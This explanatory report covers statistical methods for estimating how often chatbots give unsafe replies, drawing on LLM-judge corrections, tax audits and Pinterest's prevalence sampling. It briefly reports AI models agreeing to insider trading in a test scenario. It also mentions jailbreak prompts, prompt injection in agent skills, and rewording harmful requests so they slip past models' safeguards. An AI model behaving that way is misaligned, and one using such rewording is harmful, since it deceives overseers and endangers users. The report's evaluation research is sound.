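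*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that unequal error rates can reverse a comparison between two models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the uncorrected judge put it 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with an s − f of 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The shared correction in effect divided the 12.7-point gap by about 0.38, which enlarged the judge's error. These tests measured correctness and used an unusually poor judge, but the remedy of measuring the judge's errors separately for each version applies equally to safety.

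The judge may also change. Rohlfs and colleagues report that when a vendor upgraded the model behind one judge, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day. The same version of the judge therefore needs to grade both the old and new versions of a product, ideally at the same time.

### Why a balanced validation set misleads

Researchers often validate a judge on a set with about as many failures as good replies. On 100 of each, the invented judge would be right about 95% of the time, and almost every flag would be correct. But the set would provide little information about the false positive rate. A judge that wrongly flagged 1% of good replies, ten times the invented judge's rate, would still have a 37% chance of wrongly flagging none of the 100. If that judge were used on traffic, the safeguard would appear to reduce failures by only 2%.

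How researchers choose the set also affects the error rates they calculate from it. For *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), two authors labeled 100 replies that a GPT-4o-mini judge had called unsafe and 100 it had called safe. They agreed with the judge on 93% of the replies and found 112 unsafe replies in total. The judge therefore wrongly flagged one reply and missed 13, for a sensitivity of 99/112, or 88%.

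That figure holds only when the judge flags half of all replies. If it flagged 5% of a model's replies and 13% of the unflagged replies were unsafe, the true unsafe rate would be 17.3% and the judge's sensitivity would be 29%. As with any oversampled set, each reply needs a weight before the results describe the population.

Judges are also more likely to flag some good replies than others. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector wrongly flagged 12% of ordinary harmless cases but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless cases that resemble attacks. The detector's false positive rate therefore depends on what share of the harmless cases in the test set are hard negatives.

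Safety judges probably have the same problem with conversations about self-harm. Suppose the invented judge wrongly flags 0.05% of good replies in benign traffic, 2% in elevated-risk traffic and 10% in high-risk traffic. Its average false positive rate over all traffic is still just under 0.1%, but on high-risk prompts it now measures a fall from 26% to 16.4%, a reduction of 37% instead of 60%. Validating the judge on equal numbers of replies from each stratum would give a pooled false positive rate of 3.6%. Using that rate in the Rogan-Gladen correction would give an estimated prevalence of −4% in all traffic.

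The company can avoid this by correcting each stratum with the judge's error rates in that stratum, then combining the results by share of traffic. It can also weight the validation sample to match traffic, as Dobi and colleagues do at Pinterest. Lee and colleagues show in simulations that the Rogan-Gladen estimator remains unbiased when the validation set and the test data have different shares of failures. But they assume that the judge is equally likely to misclassify a good reply in either set, and a validation set full of difficult cases breaks that assumption.

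Judges make larger errors on other kinds of text. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges' verdicts with 6,442 human-verified labels in tests where attackers try to make a model misbehave. On average, the judges did only slightly better than chance, partly because attacks can produce distorted text unlike the harmful replies that judges learn to recognize. An attack may therefore appear to succeed more often only because it causes the judge to flag harmless text.

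Raw agreement is a poor measure of a judge's quality when harm is rare. A judge that flagged nothing would agree with the truth on 99.95% of the invented company's replies, while the judge that catches 90% of failures would agree on only 99.90%. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found this effect when they gave six judges the same replies in six languages. On replies about topics such as financial advice, one judge, Command-A, gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time. Its Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.09, because it called nearly everything safe. Another judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, called most of the advice replies unsafe. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was right.

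Human labels also contain errors, and clinicians who grade ChatGPT's replies sometimes disagree, but all of the corrections here treat the human verdict as correct.

### Combining machine labels with human ones

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combines many machine labels with a few human ones without estimating sensitivity or the false positive rate. The judge labels a large number of replies, N, and people label a separate random sample of n replies that the judge has also labeled. With 1 for a failure and 0 for a good reply:

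estimated prevalence = λ × (average judge label over the N replies) + average of (human label − λ × judge label) over the n replies

The second average corrects for the judge's typical error. λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge, and at λ = 0 only the human labels count. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the judge is biased. This requires that the human-labeled replies come from the same population as the rest, or that sampling weights correct for the difference.

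The original method uses λ = 1, which would more than double the variance of the invented company's estimate compared with using human labels alone, because the company's judge makes about twice as many mistakes as there are real failures. *PPI++* (2023) prevents this by choosing λ from the data. With many machine labels, the best value is the covariance of the human and judge labels divided by the variance of the judge labels, which is about 0.31 here. The variance is then 27% lower than with human labels alone, so 10,000 human labels give the same precision as about 13,800 would without the judge. On high-risk prompts alone, where the judge is much more informative, the variance falls by 87%, and each human label gives as much precision as almost eight would without the judge.

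The stratified form applies the formula within each stratum, with a separate λ, and weights the results by each stratum's share before adding them. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. They estimated what share of 2,727 machine-written summaries were fully supported by their source documents. They divided the summaries into ten groups by the judge's score and gave more human labels to groups where the judge was less certain. With 300 human ratings, the estimate was about as precise as one from 600 human ratings alone. They caution that the intervals are guaranteed only for large samples. A sample with five failures does not count as large for this purpose.

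The table compares methods for estimating the invented company's prevalence before the safeguard, given 10,000 human labels and as many machine labels as needed. The judge has the original error rates of 90% and 0.1% in every stratum.

| Method | Relative standard error |
|---|---:|
| Rogan-Gladen correction, random human sample | 74% |
| Human labels only, random sample | 45% |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 39% |
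| Human labels only, best allocation by risk stratum | 25% |
| Stratified prediction-powered inference, by risk stratum | 21% |
| Human labels only, best allocation by the judge's verdict | 16% |

The most precise method, and one of the simplest, is two-phase sampling with the judge's verdict in place of a risk score, so the judge's mistakes cannot bias the estimate. The judge classifies about 600,000 replies, and people label about 870 of those it flags and 9,130 of those it passes. Because these strata depend on the replies, each version of the model needs its own shares and weights.

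Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, using three sets of human preferences and 19 question-answering systems. After they divided replies into ten groups by the judge's score, the best correction of the kind used in prediction-powered inference reduced the mean squared error by only another 1–5% in their main tests. They recommend starting with human labels allocated in proportion to group size. Departing from those proportions sometimes reduced the error more, but it could increase the error when the judge was confident and people's verdicts still varied.

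When failures are rare, the replies that the judge passes pose the same problem as a small benign sample. The 9,130 that people check would contain 0.4 failures on average. If people found none, the company would estimate the prevalence at about 44 per 100,000, but the passed replies could still contain up to 33 more per 100,000.

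## How audits and online platforms measure rare violations

Tax agencies, financial auditors and online platforms look for violations in populations too large to check in full. Like a chatbot company, they need to find the worst cases and to estimate how common violations are.

### Why an audit's hit rate is not the rate of violations

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses operational audits to recover money, so it aims them at tax returns that probably understate the tax due. It runs separate audits on a stratified random sample of returns, through its National Research Program, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid.

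Suppose a country has a million tax returns and 100,000 of them contain errors. The tax agency audits 10,000 suspicious returns and finds errors in 6,000. Its hit rate of 60% is six times the true rate of 10% because it picked returns that were likely to be wrong. Better software could later raise the hit rate to 80% even if taxpayers were no less honest than before. The share of flagged conversations in which a chatbot fails is the same kind of hit rate.

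For the research program, the IRS groups taxpayers by income and the tax credits they claim, divides the groups into strata, and draws returns at random from each stratum. Examiners then check each return almost line by line. Every audited return has a sampling weight, and one audit represents thousands of similar taxpayers, according to *Tax Administration*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). From these audits and other data, the IRS estimated that taxpayers failed to pay an average of $496 billion a year on time in 2014–2016, about 15% of what they owed (GAO, *Tax Gap*, 2024). Bell's *IRS delays release of latest Tax Gap amount* reported in September 2026 that the agency had postponed its next estimate.

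The IRS's research sample of tax returns has shrunk from 45,000 in 2001 to 14,200 in 2015 and 4,000 in 2021. All else being equal, the drop since 2015 nearly doubles the margin of error. The IRS now uses AI models to help choose the returns. It draws 1,500 at random from groups that cover all returns, and picks another 2,500 because the models predict a large change in the tax due. Only the 1,500 can represent the whole population on their own. The number of sampled returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, has fallen from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500. GAO found that the IRS had dropped its old sampling method before evaluating the new one, and had set no targets for judging the new method.

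Random selection does not reveal errors that examiners overlook. The IRS adjusts for differences in examiners' skill and experience, which raises its estimate of the tax lost when individuals underreport from $145 billion to $278 billion, in effect assuming that audits find only 52% of the missing money. In a pilot on returns with incomes above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers identified different potential problems than the usual examiners did. If the usual examiners all miss a certain kind of evasion, comparing them with one another won't reveal it. Similarly, comparing several judges of chatbot replies won't reveal a problem that all of them miss.

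Operational audits can still contribute to the estimate, although the IRS does not select them at random. *Combining Operational and NRP data with Statistical Controls for Bias* (Roy, Collins and colleagues, 2022) reports that an IRS working group recommended exploring ways to supplement the research sample with them. A conference abstract from the Tax Policy Center (2022) outlines one method, which gives each operational audit a weight of 1, so that it represents only itself. The method then reduces each research audit's weight by the estimated percentage of similar returns that get operational audits. If a research audit represents 5,000 taxpayers and 20% of similar returns get operational audits, its weight falls to 4,000, because the operational audits already count the other 1,000 taxpayers.

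A chatbot company could treat user reports in this way. If it reviews every reported conversation, it can count each confirmed failure once and randomly sample only the conversations that nobody reported. The reviews would have to be equally thorough in both groups. The tax version does not meet this requirement, because operational audits cover only specific issues on a return.

### One set of audits for both purposes

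*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the IRS could use the same audits to recover money and estimate unpaid tax. The researchers used the research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the population, so they already knew what an audit of each return would find. Each year, they used a selection method to choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and the results became available to the method a year later. They repeated this 20 times, each time on a different random 80% of the data.

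Adaptive bin sampling, a method for choosing which tax returns to audit, starts with a model that predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find. It converts these predictions into risk scores, with a setting that controls how strongly a high prediction raises a return's chance of selection, and groups returns with similar scores into strata. For each audit, it picks a stratum with probability proportional to the stratum's average score, then picks a return at random within it. Because every return has a known chance of selection, the Horvitz-Thompson formula gives an unbiased estimate for the population by weighting each audited return by the inverse of that chance. The IRS could also set a minimum chance for each stratum to prevent extreme weights.

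The table compares this method with simpler ones. The bias and standard deviation are percentages of the true average adjustment.

| Audits and estimate | Tax found | Bias | Standard deviation | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random audits | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |
| Highest predictions, with a model's estimate | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus some random audits, with a model's estimate | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
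| The same mixture, with an estimate from the random audits alone | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, with weights | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |

Adaptive bin sampling found 3.2 times as much tax as random audits, but the standard deviation of its estimate was 1.7 times as large, so it would need about 2.8 times as many audits to be as precise. Its estimate was still more precise than one based only on the few random audits in a mixture, because it could use all 600 results.

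The table also shows how much a hit rate depends on which cases are audited. Random audits found at least $200 in 46.9% of cases, compared with 63.5% for audits of the cases with the highest predictions. The 46.9% figure leaves out the research sample's weights, so it is not the national rate.

Henderson and colleagues consider the model-based estimates unacceptable for many public uses because nothing guarantees that they are unbiased. In these data, though, the model's estimate from the mixture was the most accurate, with a typical error (combining bias and standard deviation) of about 10%, compared with 25% for adaptive bin sampling. But when an agency pools several years of results, a model's bias persists, while the random error of a weighted estimate shrinks.

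### Why financial auditors check the largest items in full

Financial auditors often use monetary-unit sampling, which samples dollars instead of invoices. Suppose a company's accounts list $1 million in invoices, of which ten are for $50,000 and 1,000 are for $500. The auditor picks a random dollar among the first 20,000 and every 20,000th dollar after that, then checks the invoice each one belongs to. A $500 invoice has a 2.5% chance (500/20,000) of being checked. A $50,000 invoice is larger than the gap between chosen dollars, so the auditor always checks it.

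This plan covers all ten large invoices and about 25 small ones. A simple random sample of 35 invoices would miss all ten large ones about 70% of the time, although they account for half the money. Checking all ten removes the sampling error from that half.

Suppose the auditor finds that one large invoice is $6,000 too high and one small invoice is $100 too high. The large invoice represents only itself, so it adds $6,000 to the estimated total error. The small one had a 2.5% chance of selection, so it adds $100/0.025, or $4,000, bringing the estimate to $10,000. If the 25 small invoices had contained no errors, the rule of three would still give an upper bound on the error of about 12% of the money in small invoices, or $60,000, assuming that no invoice is too high by more than its full amount.

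The method is much worse at finding amounts that are too low. If the company owes $10,000 on an invoice but lists it as $100, the auditor has only a 0.5% chance of selecting it. If the auditor does select it, the estimate changes by $9,900/0.005, or nearly $2 million. An invoice missing from the accounts has no chance of being selected. A chatbot company that samples by risk score has the same problem when its classifier scores a dangerous conversation as harmless.

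### Measuring violations by views

Online platforms usually measure violations by views, so a post seen a million times counts more than one that nobody saw. Meta defines prevalence as the estimated share of content views that went to content that broke its rules. YouTube's violative view rate is the equivalent measure for videos. Neither figure measures the share of posts that break the rules or the number of posts the company removed.

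Pinterest measures the same kind of share every day. In the system that Dobi and colleagues describe, each post has a number of views that day, C, and a label, Y, which is 1 if the post breaks a given policy and 0 otherwise:

prevalence = sum of (C × Y) / sum of C

Pinterest can't label every post, so it draws a sample in which each post's chance of selection is proportional to a sampling weight:

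w = C^ν × (s^γ + ε)

Here, s is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and risk affect selection, and ε is a small constant that keeps every post eligible. With both exponents at 0, all posts are equally likely to enter the sample. With ν at 1 and γ at 0, the method is the same as picking views at random. Pinterest normally sets both to 1, which favors posts that are both popular and risky. A new post with no score yet gets a substitute, such as the day's median score.

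To correct for the uneven selection, Pinterest divides each sampled post's views by its selection probability p:

estimated prevalence = sum of (C × Y / p) / sum of (C / p)

With both exponents at 1, the views cancel, and each sampled post counts in proportion to 1/(s + ε). Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 200 posts with a score of 0.5, of which 30 break the policy, and 800 with a score of 0.01, of which one does. If ε is negligible, each post in the risky group counts as 2 and each of the others as 100:

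(30 × 2 + 1 × 100) / (200 × 2 + 800 × 100) = 160 / 80,400 = 0.20%

The unweighted rate would be 3.1%. One low-scoring violation accounts for more than 60% of the weighted numerator, so the estimate would be less than half as large without it.

In Pinterest's simulations, ε is one millionth. A post with a score near zero can still be sampled, but it almost never would be, and if it were, its weight could be as high as a million. With ε at 0.1, no weight could exceed 10. A company that worries about failures its classifier misses should set ε above zero and high enough to keep the largest possible weight acceptable.

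Pinterest can also use the same sample to produce separate estimates for different countries or parts of the site, because it records how many of each sampled post's views came from each one. The estimates for small groups are less precise.

### Tuning the sample

To set up a measurement for a new policy, Pinterest first decides the smallest weekly change it needs to detect. It then runs the system for a few days with γ at 0 and at 1. If the sample contains too few violations, Pinterest raises γ, but only while the effective sample size stays above a target.

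Dobi and colleagues tested these choices in a simulation with 300,000 posts, 0.5% of which were violations. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the 95% interval 46% narrower, which would otherwise have required about 3.4 times as many labels. Raising γ to 2 narrowed the interval by roughly another 15%. At 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1 because a few posts with very large weights determined each estimate.

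Kish's effective sample size is a poor guide to precision here, as it was for the invented company. It falls from 100% of the sample when γ is 0 to 43% when γ is 1, yet the estimate becomes more precise. When the researchers made the risk scores much less accurate, the effective sample size rose slightly, but the interval widened by 63%. Pinterest therefore also monitors the number of violations in the sample. Even with the inaccurate scores, the interval was about 12% narrower than without any scores.

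The simulation favors the method, however. A weighted estimate becomes unstable when the classifier gives some violations low risk scores, and the main simulation has almost no such violations. Under the distributions the researchers chose, fewer than one violation in 5,000 would have a risk score below 0.2. They say they did not fit any of the simulation's settings to real data.

Pinterest keeps its prevalence figures and the quality of its risk models confidential, so evidence from the live system is limited. In three policy areas, sampling by risk and views found 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone. These figures don't measure the gain in precision, since in the simulation the setting that found the most violations gave the worst estimates.

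Pinterest also reports the smallest weekly changes it can typically detect, which range from 5.0% to 6.5% of prevalence with 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. If the invented company labeled 50,000 random replies a day, the smallest weekly change it could detect would be about 30%. To match the 6.0% that Pinterest reports for that number of labels, it would need to cut the variance by a factor of about 25. Pinterest's violations must be much more common, its risk scores very good, or both. Pinterest's calculation also treats errors on different days as independent, which the researchers call a best case. In many policy areas, changes in the mix of topics and in labeling quality, which more labels don't fix, cause more of the daily variation than sampling does.

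### Checking the labels

Pinterest uses a language model to label its daily sample of posts. Before using the model to measure violations of a policy, Pinterest tests it on posts that policy specialists have labeled and compares the model's results with the majority vote of three human reviewers. Once measurement begins, people check a random part of each day's sample.

Different models can give very different results. In one policy area, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 14 percentage points fewer violations than a single trained reviewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 4 points more. Switching between them could change the measured prevalence considerably even if nothing on the site had changed. The majority vote of three model labels was 5 points below the human reviewer in that area and 0.4 points below in another.

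In the area where the three-model vote missed 5 percentage points more violations than the human reviewer, its false positive rate was 2.7 points lower. So the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the acceptable posts in the test set, though the rate may differ in ordinary traffic.

Pinterest normally reports the uncorrected rate. It applies the Rogan-Gladen correction when the false positive rate reaches about 10% of the measured prevalence, or when the model's disagreement with people becomes almost as large as the changes Pinterest wants to detect. For the invented judge, the false positive rate is about 70% of the measured prevalence.

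Pinterest is especially suspicious of sudden increases in the measured rate of a rare violation, because false positives tend to inflate it. When an alert fires, Pinterest relabels the same posts and sends the most influential violations to specialists. An evaluator who copies this procedure should apply it equally to sudden decreases, because rechecking only increases would leave errors uncorrected when the judge starts to miss more failures.

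### Combining strata with risk scores

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro monitor classifiers with stratified importance sampling, which combines strata and risk scores. An evaluator first divides the cases into strata and allocates labels to each stratum in proportion to its size. Within each stratum, the evaluator draws cases with probabilities based on a risk score, then corrects for those probabilities.

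Combining strata with sampling by score helped when the scores were weak. On a set of 30,000 credit card customers, with 500 labels, sampling by score alone was only 1.02 times as efficient as random sampling, strata alone were 1.11 times as efficient, and the combination was 1.42 times as efficient. On a set of small color images, scores alone (1.62) did about as well as the combination (1.59).

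Giving labels in proportion to size can do harm when failures are rare and the strata follow risk. Suppose the invented company's scores already divide its 10,000 labels among the three risk levels in the best way for estimating prevalence. Adding those levels as strata with proportional labels would raise the relative standard error from 25% to 43%. (The condition that Marsigli and Lopez de Haro give for an improvement wrongly predicts one here, because it compares failure rates between strata without applying the sampling weights.)

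The company can avoid this by choosing strata that have little to do with risk, such as languages. It can also keep the risk strata and give each one the number of labels it would have received on average if the company had sampled by score alone. Adding strata then can't make the estimate less precise.

### When separate weights can be multiplied

Evaluators often want to oversample on several characteristics at once. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, a survey of agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that an AI agent can load for a particular task. An automated scan of 31,132 skills from two online marketplaces found potential vulnerabilities in 26.1% of them. To compare categories of skill, the researchers also used a sample of 1,218. Skills with scripts made up 40% of this sample but 11.5% of the population. Each marketplace supplied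 half of the sample, although one had 64.4% of all skills.

In the sample, 38.7% of skills had potential vulnerabilities. To correct this figure, the researchers multiplied two weights for each skill, one for scripts and one for the marketplace. The script weight for skills with scripts was 0.115/0.40, or 0.29, and the marketplace weight for skills from the larger marketplace was 0.644/0.50, or 1.29. A skill with scripts from the larger marketplace therefore had a combined weight of 0.37. The weighted rate was 27.3%, close to the result of the full scan.

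Multiplying is correct if the two characteristics are unrelated in both the population and the sample. If they are related, multiplying is correct only if each combination is more or less common than chance would predict by the same factor in both. Liu and colleagues do not report the number of skills in each combination, so readers can't check this.

Multiplying separate weights for age and risk can cause a large error. Suppose teenagers send 10% of a chatbot's messages, 1% of all messages are high-risk, and teenagers send half of the high-risk ones. An evaluator samples equal numbers of messages from all four combinations of age and risk. The correct weight for a high-risk message from a teenager is 0.005/0.25, or 0.02. Multiplying the separate weights gives (0.10/0.50) × (0.01/0.50), or 0.004, which is five times too small. If the chatbot fails on 20% of high-risk messages from teenagers,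 5% of those from adults and 0.01% of all others, the true prevalence is 135 per 100,000, but the estimate is 75. The evaluator can prevent this error by counting how often each combination occurs in the logs and weighting by those counts.

The sample's vulnerability rate also seems inconsistent with the survey's full scan, which found potential vulnerabilities in 40.6% of skills with scripts and 24.2% of those without. At those rates, a sample in which 40% of skills have scripts should have a rate of about 31%, but the actual rate was 38.7%. Weighting by scripts alone would lower the 38.7% to 27.3% only if about 63% of the sampled skills with scripts were vulnerable.

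One likely reason is that the researchers also oversampled rare types of vulnerability, and their weights do not correct for this. The scan found prompt injection, meaning instructions that manipulate the agent, in 0.7% of all skills. In the sample, the rate was between 3% and 19% in the categories the researchers list. The close match between 27.3% and 26.1% may therefore be partly luck. For the same reason, an evaluator who adds known failures to a random sample of chatbot replies needs to keep them separate or record their chances of selection.

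### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot company can use most of these methods with little change. It can also copy Pinterest's practice of storing each sampled post's weight and label, along with the versions of the model, prompt and policy used to assign the label, so that staff can trace any published figure.

The biggest practical difference is that a chatbot's reply has no view count. Usually one person reads it once, so C is 1 for every reply and only the risk score affects selection. A popular post keeps collecting views until the platform removes it, so removing one post can prevent thousands of harmful views. A chatbot writes a new reply each time, so finding one bad reply prevents others only if the company changes the model or product.

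The number of replies in a conversation can serve as a weight, much as views do. Suppose 90% of conversations have 5 replies each, of which 0.02% fail, and 10% have 55 replies each, of which 0.2% fail. The long conversations contain 55% of all replies, so the overall failure rate per reply is 0.119%. An evaluator who picks conversations at random, labels one reply from each and ignores conversation length would estimate 0.038%, less than a third of the true rate. Weighting each labeled reply by the number of replies in its conversation corrects this.

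Chatbot failures such as confirming a delusion also have no natural unit of severity, whereas auditors can add up errors in dollars. Counting all failures equally can be misleading. In the survey of agent skills, about half of the flagged skills had only minor problems, such as not specifying the versions of software they rely on. Only 5.2% of all skills had problems serious enough to suggest malice or an immediate risk.

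A safeguard that prevents 20 dismissive replies per 100,000 lowers prevalence more than one that prevents two replies per 100,000 with instructions for self-harm. The company could give each failure a severity score, as Henderson and colleagues suggest for content moderation, and estimate the total with the same weighted formulas, which work for any number. But the result would depend on how many dismissive replies the company considers as bad as one set of instructions, so the company should also report the prevalence of each severity level. The most serious levels will need the most labels. If one failure in ten is severe, estimating the prevalence of severe failures with the same relative precision as that of all failures takes about ten times as many labels under the same sampling plan.

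## What studies of existing safety test sets find

Researchers who publish safety test sets mostly write their prompts or select them from other sources, rather than sampling from the population they want to describe, as tax agencies and platforms do. As a result, they seldom know what share of real use each prompt represents. One of the best-known early sets did start from a stratified sample, but it still ran into problems later.

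### A stratified sample from 2020

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, studied how often language models continue a piece of text with something toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. They wanted to use real sentences from the web, but Perspective API, an automatic toxicity scorer, rated only 2.1% of the documents in their source collection as toxic. They therefore divided the scorer's 0-to-1 scale into four equal ranges and drew 25,000 sentences from each.

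They then cut every sentence in two and used the first half as the prompt. Half of the sentences scored above 0.5, but only 22% of the prompts did, because the toxic words usually fell in just one half of a sentence. An evaluator who shortens or rewrites sampled conversations should recheck the strata afterward.

Each model wrote 25 continuations per prompt, and a prompt counted as a failure if at least one of them was toxic. Under this measure, a failure rate of 48% is possible even if only 2% of continuations are toxic. GPT-2 failed on 88% of toxic prompts and 48% of non-toxic prompts. Further training on non-toxic text lowered these rates to 59% and 23%, relative reductions of 33% and 52%. With no prompt, the rate fell from 33% to 9%, a relative reduction of 73%. The absolute reductions were much closer, at 29, 25 and 24 percentage points. Gehman and colleagues reported the groups separately,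 and their results show that a test on toxic prompts alone would have understated the relative benefit for ordinary text.

The strata became outdated because the company that runs Perspective API keeps retraining it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the same texts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, and the highest range held about 5,200 sentences instead of 25,000.

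A change in how outputs are scored can look like the effect of a mitigation. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the published outputs of UDDIA, a method for making models less toxic, its average worst-case score fell from 33.2% to 23.6%. Anyone who compared a new method with the old published figure would have credited the new method with that drop. Rescoring also moved one model from 35th to 23rd place in a public ranking of 37. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed control set of texts and rescoring it whenever a new model joins the ranking. If the control scores have changed, every earlier model needs rescoring too.

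Sampling weights are an exception because they depend on each item's chance of selection when the evaluator drew the sample. The evaluator should therefore keep the original scores for weighting, even after rescoring the items with a better classifier.

### How common harmful prompts are in public chat data

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed the *ToxicChat* test set to match the share of toxic prompts in real use. They randomly sampled first messages sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna, an open chatbot, over two weeks in spring 2023. Of the 10,166 prompts they kept, 7.1% were toxic and 1.75% were jailbreak attempts.

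To save work, they accepted prompts with very low Perspective scores as harmless without reading them, which removed about 60% of the first batch. In a trial, this rule missed one of 48 toxic prompts, so the 7.1% is probably a little low. But with only 48 cases to judge from, the rule could be missing as many as 11% of toxic prompts.

These tools worked far worse when applied in the usual way. At the recommended threshold of 0.7, Perspective caught only 2.7% of the prompts that people had labeled toxic, and OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7%. Lin and colleagues explain that developers had trained these detectors mostly on social media posts, whereas chatbot users often phrase harmful requests as friendly questions. The labor-saving rule used a threshold of about 0.04 instead. Scores can therefore be good enough for sorting traffic into strata even when they are useless for deciding whether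 a given prompt is toxic.

To build *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations, and collected about a million conversations. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages as toxic, and a second classifier flagged 8.12%. Both flagged 3.73% of messages, and at least one flagged 10.46%. The estimated share of toxic messages is therefore almost three times as high when one flag is enough as when both classifiers must agree.

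The share of flagged messages varies far more between collections. The same OpenAI tool flagged 3.08% of user messages in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large set of real conversations, and 0.16% in ShareGPT, which contains conversations that users chose to share. WildChat's rate is 38 times ShareGPT's. People who share conversations probably leave out the embarrassing ones, and WildChat's users didn't need an account. None of these collections is a random sample of how people use a commercial product.

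The overall rate is also a poor guide to how common any particular harm is. Sexual content made up 88.5% of the messages that OpenAI's tool flagged in WildChat, so messages flagged only for other reasons were about 0.7% of all messages. Yu and colleagues took a self-harm share of 0.05% from WildChat, or five messages in a random 10,000. Even a broad topic can be rare. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) identified 14,727 prompts about security or privacy in 3.2 million WildChat conversations, fewer than one for every 200.

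A few people can also account for much of the harmful traffic. Zhao and colleagues found that only 211 users were behind 3,903 recorded uses of one jailbreak prompt that circulated online. An evaluator who samples messages containing that prompt should treat the user as the unit of analysis, or at least limit how many messages each user can contribute.

### What public safety sets contain

Public safety sets contain far more harmful requests than any of these collections, but the requests differ from set to set. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, grouped the prompts of five recent sets by meaning and found six main kinds of harm, spread unevenly. One set concentrated on privacy, another emphasized self-harm, and typical prompt lengths also differed. A self-harm safeguard tested on the privacy set would show almost no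 effect. Developers also rarely use the same sets. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of open safety datasets, describes the choice of datasets for new model releases as highly idiosyncratic and limited to a small fraction of those available.

Many sets also contain fewer distinct prompts than their size suggests. In *Intent Laundering* (2026), Golchin and Wetter found that over 45% of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, were nearly identical to another prompt in the set. At a looser similarity threshold, only 11% of the prompts were unlike all the others, compared with 94% in an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. Error bars that treat all 520 prompts as independent would therefore be too narrow.

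Golchin and Wetter also report that once overtly alarming wording was removed, average failure rates rose from about 4% to 88% on AdvBench and from about 11% to 79% on HarmBench, a second well-known set. A good score on either set is therefore weak evidence about how a model treats harmful requests that sound ordinary.

In the broadest review of how researchers design these tests, Yu and colleagues coded 210 safety benchmarks for the kinds of risk they covered, how they turned results into numbers, and how those numbers were linked to harm in the world. Of the 210, 170 tested only known risks with prepared triggers, such as a list of jailbreaks, and 33 searched for new examples of risks that researchers already expected. Most benchmarks used fixed data (186) and relied on single exchanges instead of longer conversations (143). Yu and colleagues caution that counts from manual coding are indicative,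 but the imbalance is too large for a few coding errors to explain.

In 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only result was a pass or failure rate. Yu and colleagues object to calling such a rate the probability of unsafe behavior, because it describes only the chosen prompts. They prefer "observed frequency". Almost all the benchmarks (198) acknowledged some uncertainty, but usually in a disclaimer instead of a calculation.

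They suggest two remedies. One is to sample prompts in proportion to real use, which brings back the problem of dilution. The other is to keep the existing sets and also report a figure adjusted for how common each kind of request is, as in the calculation for Claude 3 Haiku.

Yu and colleagues also tried such an adjustment on conversations between American teenagers and chatbots. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both fell below the standard for a good reply 12.5% of the time. The estimated burden of harm was about 14 times higher for the GPT model, mainly because they put ChatGPT's share of use at 59% and Claude's at 3%. Failure rates alone would not show this difference because they don't account for the number of users. The exact ratio rests on rough assumptions about who uses which chatbot and how often, and the model judge agreed exactly with an expert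 on only 77% of 30 replies.

Weak sampling is common outside safety as well. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 language-model benchmarks, most of them tests of ability. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that were easy to get. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

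Publishing a prompt can make it unrepresentative. In a scenario published in 2024, a model under pressure has the chance to trade illegally on inside information. Over 100 runs, Llama 3.3 went along with the trade more than 85% of the time when given the original wording, but only about 1% of the time when given much shorter versions. Qwen 3 went along about 30% of the time with slightly shorter versions and never with much shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version.

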